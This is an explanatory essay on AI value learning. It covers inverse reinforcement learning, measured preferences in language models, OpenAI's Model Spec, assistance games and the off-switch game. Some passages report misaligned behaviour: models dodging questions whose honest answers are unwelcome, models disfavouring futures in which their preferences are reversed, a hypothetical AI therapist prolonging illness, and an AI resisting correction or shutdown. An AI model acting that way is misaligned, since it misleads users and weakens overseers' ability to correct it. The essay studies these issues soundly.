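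A critic objected that an AI stuck with a fuzzy goal could waste vast resources on things people might have valued but don't. Such an AI might also hinder people from working out their own values, since their conclusions could lead them to switch it off or change it. It would be safe only if it already accepted correction, and then its safety would come mostly from its corrigibility. Armstrong accepted that some value would be lost, but thought the loss could be worth bearing to avoid the disaster of maximising the wrong thing with full confidence, especially if extra resources matter less to people the more they have.

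*The Specification Trap* takes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin the view that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. On this view, there is no right exchange rate between liberty and equality. A utility function puts everything on one scale, so it can't represent such values completely, however precisely their boundaries are drawn.

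Preferences that leave some options unranked avoid the single scale, but *The Specification Trap* objects that they only postpone the problem until the machine acts. It then has to apply hidden weights, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, and asking becomes impractical when the machine makes millions of decisions.

The argument is strong against the claim that a machine could infer the correct weights from human behaviour, but weaker against the claim that it could serve people well, since people face the same problem. Alice may have to choose between a job she loves and living near her parents, and pick one without believing it scored higher. If she would accept either choice as her own, an arbitrary pick by a machine needn't go against her values. Such a pick matters much more when the machine chooses for millions of people who would have chosen differently.

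Alice can know her values even if they are incommensurable. She may know that she cares about both her work and her parents, and be right that no exchange rate exists between them.

Humans therefore know their values only in part. Most people can name many things they care about, and they are usually right about what they want at the moment. They are much less reliable about why they want something, how they would trade it against something else, and what they would want in circumstances they have never met. Some of those questions may have no answer. Still, Alice differs from a value learner mainly in having values of her own, and much less in how well she knows them. Her values can affect what she does even when she misunderstands them, whereas the booking program has no basis for preferring one room to another until it learns what she wants.

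### Many attachments at once

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains produce motivation, described what having values in this way might involve. He was responding to a story in which wizards summon a superhuman being that strongly wants to help its summoner. The being reasons its way to a surprising conclusion about who its summoner is.

Byrnes thinks human motivation works differently. A person builds a model of the world from many observations, and also receives examples of things that are good to do. Her brain matches these examples to concepts in her model, usually several at once. Suppose Alice warmly thanks her human assistant, Ben, for finding her a good room. Ben may come to like helping Alice, helping his employer and arranging pleasant trips, all because of the same event.

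Usually these motives agree, but they conflict if a lawyer proves to Ben that his employer is, and always was, a holding company that wants Alice to sleep in the cheapest hostel in town. Ben's wish to help his employer then favours the hostel, but his wish to help Alice still favours the quiet room, so he feels torn. Byrnes expects Ben to side with Alice, because his rewards fit "Alice, who is standing right here" much better than they fit an abstract idea many steps removed from his experience. A value learner whose only goal was to help its employer would book the hostel.

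Vanessa Kosoy, the alignment researcher who wrote the story, replied that people do act on abstract beliefs against their vivid feelings. Surgeons cut people open, doctors inject patients with substances derived from pathogens, and some believers have done terrible things because they thought a god would otherwise send them to hell. Byrnes suspected that the believers usually had more direct motives, such as wanting to fit in. That explains surgery less well, although surgeons can watch their patients recover, which gives the abstract theory considerable vivid support. Concrete attachments probably make people slower to act on strange arguments but don't always stop them.

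Byrnes would want a stronger guarantee for an AI. He suggested that it notice when its motives conflict, and then either keep looking for a plan that seems good in every way or stop and ask its supervisor. Kosoy objected that a system that stopped at every tiny conflict would never do anything, so its designers would have to let it ignore some conflicts.

### Do language models have preferences of their own?

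A trained language model is more like Ben than like Dewey's value learner. Its developers first train a network to predict text, then adjust it to produce more of the outputs that people or automatic graders rate highly. Neither stage needs to give the model a list of candidate utility functions or a rule for learning which one is the user's. Training strengthens whatever tendencies led to good ratings, and these can affect the model's behaviour directly, as Ben's fondness for Alice affects his. The model may well acquire a tendency to find out what its user wants, but it can acquire other tendencies too.

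Researchers have tried to measure whether these tendencies amount to preferences, meaning stable dispositions to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, presenting the options in both orders, and pooled the answers.

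They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The method treats the utility of an outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that the model picks x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ turns a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the parrot has a mean of 1 and a kayak a mean of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the parrot about 84% of the time.

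Larger models fitted this picture better. They were less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. Their choices among gambles also came closer to maximizing expected utility, and the researchers could predict an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

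Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's fitted utility function valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, although a direct question might get the answer that it prefers no country's people. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show a model would actively resist such a change.

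These are answers to hypothetical questions, and a model can answer consistently without caring about the outcomes. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model could choose a shorter or longer version of the same task, such as alphabetizing 20 words or 40. Models tended to pick the shorter version more often for tedious work than for creative work, even when both kinds of work required the same amount of output. When the models could choose which questions to answer, nearly all of them favored questions designed to produce the kind of writing they did when told to write whatever they wanted.

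The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues put the penalty at 310 Elo points, which means the models would choose an otherwise similar question over such a question about 86% of the time. They argue that training objectives don't easily explain several of these preferences, since developers want models that do tedious work and answer honestly. But they couldn't compare the models with versions from before post-training, so they can't tell when in training the preferences arose.

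More capable models had circular preferences less often here too. But the order of the options strongly affected some models' choices, and a model that always takes the first option will look incoherent when the researchers shuffle the order. Without the models that had a strong order bias, the trend weakened somewhat for the questions and was no longer distinguishable from chance for a set of professional tasks. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep those models in, because a model whose choices depend on order is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable, but some of the apparent growth in coherence may then come from models ceasing to favour one position.

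Other irrelevant details also affect models' choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between earlier and later rewards. Changing the surrounding scenario shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), the wording of the prompt strengthened or suppressed individual preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found models coherent about the economic content of a choice and consistently averse to risk, but distinguishes this from ignoring features that shouldn't matter. Such features also influenced Tversky and Kahneman's human subjects, so this kind of inconsistency alone doesn't distinguish models from people.

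*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utility functions to seven models, and the functions predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was tied to each.

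Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged the writer to make an effort, so the models could do better. They could also respond to a stated consequence, since entries that would benefit a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached.

A ranking can therefore predict a model's choices without visibly affecting how hard the model works. This is good evidence against treating every fitted utility function as a set of goals, but weaker evidence that the models have no goals. A model may not believe the sponsor is real, and preferences might affect some behaviour without affecting the quality of an essay. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and some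 of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

### Can a model report its preferences?

If models have dispositions of their own, they might be able to describe them. Researchers can test this by giving a model a preference it couldn't guess from common sense. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose products on behalf of fictional characters. Each character had randomly assigned weights for a product's features, which the training examples never stated. The researchers then asked the model, in a fresh conversation, how heavily it weighted each feature.

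*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that these answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove the two models' choices, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Models without the fine-tuning couldn't guess the weights. Training the models to report accurately also improved their reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For characters outside the training data, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model.

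An accurate self-report doesn't show how the model produced it. Models fine-tuned to make risky choices can describe themselves as risk-seeking, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes as a sign that they have access to their own workings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* suggests that fine-tuning may also have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model retrieves without observing how it decides. Similarly, a person could know that she is impatient because her sister told her.

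Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside a model while it acquired preferences in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa shopping for a washing machine. After 1,000 training steps, the model had fairly definite preferences but couldn't describe them well. Its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports of its preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its preferences.

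A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Atkinson and colleagues found that by the time a model's reports of its preferences became accurate, information about those preferences had moved to layers five or six places earlier in the stack, perhaps to where the parts of the network that produce words could use it. A smaller model in the same family, with 40 layers, reported its preferences poorly after ordinary training, but much more accurately when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

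They also measured which parts of the network mattered for choosing and which for reporting. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the overlap was 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. This suggests that an accurate report can draw on the same information as the choice. However, the preferences were simple ones that the researchers had put there themselves, and models from another family showed no comparable delay.

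Reports are less reliable in more realistic decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models medical cases and asked separately for the probability of illness and for a diagnosis. Together, the two answers reveal something about a model's priorities. If a model puts the chance of illness at 20% and still diagnoses illness, it accepts an 80% chance of a false alarm to avoid a 20% chance of missing an illness. A model that minimises expected loss would do this only if it counted a missed illness as at least four times as bad as a false alarm.

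The models were mostly but not perfectly consistent. All of them had trouble stating the priorities that best explained their diagnoses. They also all had trouble adopting different priorities specified in a prompt.

Like a person, a model can have a disposition before it can report it, describe some dispositions well, and give a misleading account of others. But training can improve a model's reports, and researchers can compare those reports with the model's internal workings, which is much harder to do with a person.

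### Telling a model to serve what people value

Developers still want something like a value learner. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

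Faithfulness is the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". A person's instructions are usually the clearest signal of what matters to them, and earlier conversations, memories and other context can add to it. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously.

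Dewey's learner treats an instruction as just one more piece of evidence about the right utility function. Suppose Alice is furious with a hotel and tells her assistant program to send an abusive email. A learner that is 90% sure she will regret it might not send the email and not tell her. OpenAI's Model Spec rejects this. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that Alice could regret the email and help her think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made.

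Alice's instruction therefore has authority that doesn't depend only on how well it predicts her considered wishes. A designer could try to get the same behaviour from a value learner by including Alice's control over her own affairs in every candidate utility function, but would then have to specify how much that control is worth. Under the Spec, models must also support oversight, correction and shutdown, and should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task appears to be part of a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise.

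Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Berlin would have expected a written list to help least in those cases.

Writing a goal down also doesn't ensure that a model has it. Yamin and colleagues found that models often failed to adopt priorities spelled out in a prompt. Training a model on a document may work better than putting a few lines in a prompt, but it adds to dispositions the model already has. Wang and colleagues tested models from companies that mostly want honest and helpful assistants, and the models still avoided questions with unwelcome answers. Such a model could be quite unsure what Alice wants, try sincerely to find out, and still be slow to tell her that the hotel she loves has bedbugs.

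## Inferring a utility function from what people do

Dewey's value learner needs a rule for inferring Alice's utility function from evidence about her. Inverse reinforcement learning is the best-studied way to get one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that scores each step, and the machine looks for behaviour with a high total score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated the problem formally in 2000.

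Engineers often use the method to make machines copy skilled people. If the copy works, it hardly matters whether the inferred reward function is the right one. *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that such a machine can at best match the person it copies. A value learner is supposed to get people more of what they care about than they could get themselves, so it has to identify which of their choices were mistakes.

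### From a booking to a belief

Suppose the booking program again thinks there is a 60% chance that Alice is a light sleeper, who gives the guesthouse 10 and the station hotel 4, and a 40% chance that she is a commuter, who gives them 2 and 9. It then sees her book the station hotel herself. To learn anything from this, it needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how a person with given utilities chooses. If it assumed that Alice always picks the best option, a single booking would prove that she was a commuter. But people misread maps and get tired of searching, so many researchers assume *noisily rational* choice, also called Boltzmann rationality:

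P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / Σ exp(β × value of each available action)

The value of an action includes the rewards it leads to later. The number β measures how reliably the person picks higher-value actions. She chooses at random if β is 0 and almost always takes the highest-value action if β is very large.

With β = 0.2, a light sleeper would book the station hotel with probability exp(0.8) / (exp(2) + exp(0.8)), or about 23%. A commuter would book it about 80% of the time. Bayes's rule multiplies each candidate's earlier probability by the probability it gave to what happened:

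- light sleeper: 0.6 × 0.23 = 0.14
- commuter: 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32

Dividing each number by their sum gives the new probabilities. The chance that Alice is a light sleeper has fallen from 60% to 30%, and a second booking at the station would lower it to 11%.

With β = 1, the first booking alone would have cut it to 0.4%. The program can't infer β from her choices alone, because the formula contains only β multiplied by value. A woman with mild tastes who chooses carefully will make the same bookings as one with strong tastes who chooses carelessly. This is the problem of finding a common unit again, and observing more bookings doesn't solve it.

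### Several reward functions for one behaviour

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the data equally well, even with the right choice model and unlimited data. This is called unidentifiability, or partial identifiability if the data rule out some functions but not all the wrong ones. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since adding 5 to the value of every outcome, for example, changes none of Alice's preferences.

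Other cases are less harmless. Suppose the guesthouse loses half of its reservations, and Alice's choices show that trying to book there is worth 5 to her. She might value a bed at 10 and being turned away at 0, but she could also value a bed at 0 and being turned away at 10. If the guesthouse then fixes its records and loses only a tenth of its reservations, trying to book is worth 9 to her under the first set of values and 1 under the second.

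Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for the three standard choice models: perfect rationality, noisy rationality and a variant that favours plans that survive mistakes. The ambiguity does no harm if the machine uses the inferred function in the environment where it observed the person. But if the probabilities linking actions to outcomes change at all, the inferred function can differ as much as possible from the true one in how it ranks courses of action.

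The same is true of the discount factor, the number a reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.9, and a candidate reward function gives her 900 extra points when she enters a café and takes away 1,000 when she leaves one step later. The loss counts as 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so the two cancel and don't affect her behavior. A machine that uses this function with a discount factor of 0.89 counts the loss as only 890, so it gains 10 points from every café visit, which is more than the difference between a good hotel and a bad one. The cancelling points could be a thousand times larger, so even a tiny difference in discounting can lead to a large error.

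Observing a perfectly rational person in enough different environments would remove this kind of ambiguity. For example, the program could find out whether Alice wanted the bed by observing her bookings after the guesthouse fixed its records.

### Planners and rewards

People aren't perfectly rational, which creates an ambiguity that observing them in new environments doesn't remove. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) describes a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

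Many pairs produce exactly the same behaviour. Four of them, applied to Alice, are:

| Planner | Reward function | What Alice is like |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly sensible, with human biases | Sleep, money and the other things she cares about | The intended Alice |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | A flawless Alice who wants every one of her habits |
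| Produces her actual behaviour from any reward function | 0 for everything | An Alice who wants nothing |
| The intended planner, applied to the reverse of whatever reward function it receives | The intended one with its signs reversed | An upside-down Alice who reliably gets what she hates |

Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the machine already knows what Alice would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't help it choose among these pairs. For any reward function, some planner turns it into her behaviour. The choice still matters once the machine acts for her, because a machine that believes in the flawless Alice will help her keep missing trains, while one that believes in the upside-down Alice will look for the noisiest room available. Whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its regret (the shortfall from the best it could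 have done) at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a thing. Applying the planner to the reward function is one short step that generates Alice's behaviour from any pair that fits her, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour. The flawless Alice and the Alice who wants nothing each need only that description and a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. The upside-down Alice is about as simple as the intended one, because two minus signs turn one into the other.

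The intended pair is probably longer than the simplest ones. It has to record how strong each of her biases is, such as how much an irrelevant number she has just seen changes the price she will pay, and why this effect might be larger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to specify which of her actions were mistakes. People from different cultures disagree about that, and the same person may judge differently on different days. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but if it is right, the intended pair could be heavily penalized. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so an intended pair 20 bits longer than a rival would start out about a million times less likely and stay that way.

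One critic replied that Occam's razor may be enough. Physicists also explain what they observe with two parts, laws and initial conditions, and one could construct equally silly pairs there, yet preferring simple explanations seems to work well in physics. The critic added that the rival pairs are only about as simple as the intended one. If the shortest description of Alice's behaviour uses her real wants and biases, then the rival pairs are modifications of that description and slightly longer, so a search for the shortest pair would find the intended one.

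A defender of the result answered that physics may really work by simple laws, but it would be astonishing if a reward function in people's heads drove everything they did. A machine could also predict Alice perfectly without separating her wants from her mistakes. It needs to separate them only to work out what she would have done without the mistakes.

I think the critic's reply is strongest against the flawless Alice and the Alice who wants nothing, since both need a full description of her behaviour and something more. It does little against the upside-down Alice, because a planner that looks for the lowest score takes no more code than one that looks for the highest. Simplicity alone would leave the machine with roughly even odds on whether she wants a quiet room or a noisy one.

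Assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random would settle that question. This mild assumption rules out the upside-down Alice and the Alice who wants nothing, but not the flawless Alice, who satisfies it perfectly. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions *normative assumptions*, because no observation of behaviour could establish them. People must share some of them, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

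Stronger assumptions rule out more pairs but are more likely to be false. One proposal in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?* amounts to assuming that people may be mistaken in anything they do except saying how they want their lives to go. The post's author thought this assumption was better than most but could still be wrong. For example, people say they want to be free from manipulation, but some of them might do better if they let an AI argue with them about their values.

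### Confidence in the wrong function

In practice, designers make their normative assumptions when they pick a choice model. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can be wrong about β and still rank every course of action correctly. It can also find the best course of action if Alice follows some other rule, as long as she is always most likely to take the best action. A learner that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error in that assumption.

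With any of the standard models, even a small error about how Alice discounts the future or how her actions lead to outcomes can make the inferred utility function badly wrong. Errors about discounting are likely, because most methods assume that people discount by a fixed factor per step, while a large body of behavioural research suggests that they discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that the inferred function will usually be badly wrong.

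A wrong choice model can also make the machine confident. Suppose Alice is a light sleeper, but her booking site lists the station hotel first, and she takes the first hotel on the list 70% of the time. The program uses the noisily rational model with β = 0.2, which ignores the list order. Under that model, a light sleeper would book the station hotel 23% of the time and a commuter 80%. Alice's 70% is much closer to the commuter's rate. After 20 bookings, 14 of them at the station, the program assigns a probability of more than 99.9% to Alice being a commuter. More bookings at the same rate raise that probability further, and the program expects to gain almost nothing by asking her.

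Other uncertainty never goes away, because if two reward functions predict the same behaviour in every situation, Bayes's rule leaves their relative odds where the designers set them. If the intended reward function and its reverse were such a pair and had equal odds, their expected rewards would cancel, and the machine would have no reason to do anything. That includes consulting Alice, since her answers couldn't change the odds, and this affects how long such a machine would defer to her.

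*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learned reward function can have a low error on its training data and still lead to very poor behaviour when a machine optimises it. The data may contain little information about unusual actions, and optimisation can favour those actions if the learned function overrates them. Similar problems persist in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on a reward function learned from people's judgements, even when developers penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

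### Inferring values from other values

People's behaviour shows only a small part of what they care about. For example, Alice would hate to find a scorpion in her hotel room, but she never has, so her bookings don't reveal this. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the *value generalization problem*. Statistics about other people help predict someone's preferences about common things such as music, but they help less with highly personal situations, and not at all with new technologies or disasters that have never happened.

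People solve the problem easily. Almost anybody would guess that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because scorpions threaten other things that people value, such as health. De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines should reason in the same way, inferring some values from others. If o is an outcome and x₁, x₂ and so on are other outcomes it affects, then

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

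V(o) is the total value of o to the person, and r(o) is the part she values for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the expected value she gets from x if o happens minus the expected value if o doesn't happen, calculated with her own probabilities.

In de Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Suppose she doesn't value the injection itself, rates having flu at −100 and staying well at 0, and believes the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 10% to 4%. The vaccination is then worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing. When the machine sees her get vaccinated, it can reason backwards to infer that she wants to avoid flu, and then predict that she will value a clean hospital ward.

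A machine that knew why landowners had favoured the old rule about airspace could have used this method to predict that they would accept aeroplanes. But the method is another choice model, with its own normative assumptions. It needs a good model of what people believe, and it assumes that their values fit together sensibly. A man might also value smoking only because he falsely thinks it is nearly harmless. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should serve what he wants now or what he would want if he knew the facts.

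### Mistaking a means for an end

An ordinary inverse reinforcement learner might infer that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. This confuses reward, r(o) in de Font-Reaulx's formula, with value, V(o). In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that confusing the two even slightly can produce the worst possible behaviour.

The example has three states, which we can think of as Alice's home, an airport and a beach. Home is worth 0 points per step, the airport −1 and the beach 20. Each step she tries to leave home, she has a 1/15 chance of succeeding. From the airport she can go straight to the beach or stay, and after one step at the beach she has to go home. If she always tries to travel, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 1.1 per step.

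In this example, a state's value is how much more total reward she can expect by starting there instead of at home. The airport has a high value because the beach comes next.

| | Home | Airport | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| 80% reward and 20% value | 0 | 2.6 | 19.8 |

If a machine learns the bottom row, keeping Alice at the airport scores 2.6 per step, while letting her travel scores only about 1.3 because she spends much of her time at home between trips. The machine therefore keeps her at the airport permanently, and her true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible. With these numbers, the machine makes this choice once value makes up about 13% of the mixture. If the beach were worth 2,000 and she escaped from home only once in a thousand attempts, a 0.15% share of value would be enough.

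Common methods of reward learning can themselves produce this confusion. People often compare two short clips of behaviour and pick the better one, and the learner assumes that they judge only the rewards within each clip. But a person may prefer a clip that ends at the airport because she expects the beach to follow. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way, a learner with unlimited data learns the value function instead of the reward function, provided that the two clips each show a single step from the same starting point and the comparisons link all the states.

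Something similar happened in an earlier experiment with Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder, where the learned reward was high. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It learns to value getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, and repeats that exercise forever, because a cured patient would leave and its reward would stop.

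Their theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example. They expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some unrewarding but useful state is easy to stay in. A learner could avoid the mistake by accounting for people's expectations about the future, but it would then need to know those expectations.

### Learning to help in Minecraft

In an assistance game, the machine acts while it learns, and the human can choose her actions partly to inform it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* notes that what the machine learns from a move depends on the human's whole policy. Seeing her put a block on the left is evidence about her goal only if she would have been less likely to put it there under a different goal.

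Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces one with more than 10^400, set in a simplified version of Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. A human and an assistant work on a house in a shared space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but only the human can see the plan. Their shared score rises by 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and falls by 1 for each incorrect one.

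PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly. An assistant that doesn't know the goal usually gets blocks wrong early in training, so the PPO assistant learned to build almost nothing. It did slightly better when its reward depended only on its own blocks, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the human from building so that it could do the work itself.

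AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. A neural network looks at the game so far and predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. The algorithm uses these predictions to simulate many possible sequences of moves before it picks one. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it with a simulated human on 1,000 games with houses that the assistant had never seen in training:

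| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight versions of the simulated human, which serves as the assistant's model of how people choose. The versions that only maximised reward built much faster than real people and predicted their moves poorly. Those that imitated recordings of five people predicted moves well but built too slowly. The best versions combined imitation with planning.

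They then used one of these to compare AssistanceZero with methods modelled on how companies train language models. One assistant learned to predict what a human builder would do next, much as a code-completion tool does. Another also learned to imitate an expert human helper. These two built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house and saved the simulated human four or five actions out of 245. The AssistanceZero assistant built 26% and saved 66 actions. They did not compare it with full RLHF, which would have been hard to apply to this game.

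Real players also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for an actual expert. They were especially impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the other wrong ones.

This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully while it is very uncertain about its goal, but it doesn't solve the problem that Mindermann and Armstrong identified. Laidlaw and colleagues gave the players their goals, so they could fit the choice model to behaviour whose purpose they knew. They couldn't do the same with Alice's bookings, because nobody has an independent record of her values.

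*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies assistance games in which a human and an assistant play many rounds and have to learn to understand each other. The human's actions are hard to choose well because each one both earns reward and sends the assistant a signal. The paper gives the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee: in the long run, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

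The assistant in this model sees the shared reward after every round, which a machine serving Alice usually couldn't. The human's preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to the assistant's actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if those preferences can respond to the assistant's actions, there are fundamental limits on what the human and assistant can learn.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Its system, REVOIR, generates several guesses about what a user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble of asking. In a test of planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences,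 against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often concluded that it should answer without asking. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at judging whether to ask, and they asked for fewer clarifications the more they reasoned.

Language models simulated the users in these tests. REVOIR also uses a language model as its choice model, to judge how well each guess fits what the user has said. If that model is wrong about how people express what they want, REVOIR may confidently skip a question it needed to ask.

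## Letting a human decide: the off-switch game

A program that asks Alice a question still makes the booking itself. Letting her cancel the booking gives her more power, because the final decision is hers. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but that works only if the machines don't prevent it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small model of when a machine has a reason to let a person switch it off.

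In the game, a robot has one action in mind, such as booking a particular hotel. The action is worth U to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- **Act** at once, bypassing her. The payoff is U.
- **Stop**, by switching itself off. The payoff is 0.
- **Defer**, by announcing the action and waiting. She then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

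Both players receive the same payoff because the robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility. A rational human therefore permits the action exactly when U is at least 0.

### Why deferring to a rational human never costs anything

Acting is worth E[U] to the robot, where E means the average over its beliefs, and stopping is worth 0. If the robot defers, the human picks the larger of U and 0, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from deferring, compared with the better of the other two options, is

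Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is never negative because, whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as the larger of E[U] and 0.

When E[U] is positive, a robot that couldn't defer would act, so Δ is the average of max(U, 0) − U. This difference is 0 when U is positive and −U when U is negative, which gives

Δ = P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

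When E[U] is positive, Δ is the expected loss that the human prevents by stopping bad actions. When E[U] is negative, a robot that couldn't defer would switch itself off, so Δ is the expected benefit of the good actions that the human lets through. Either way, the robot strictly prefers to defer if it thinks U could be either positive or negative.

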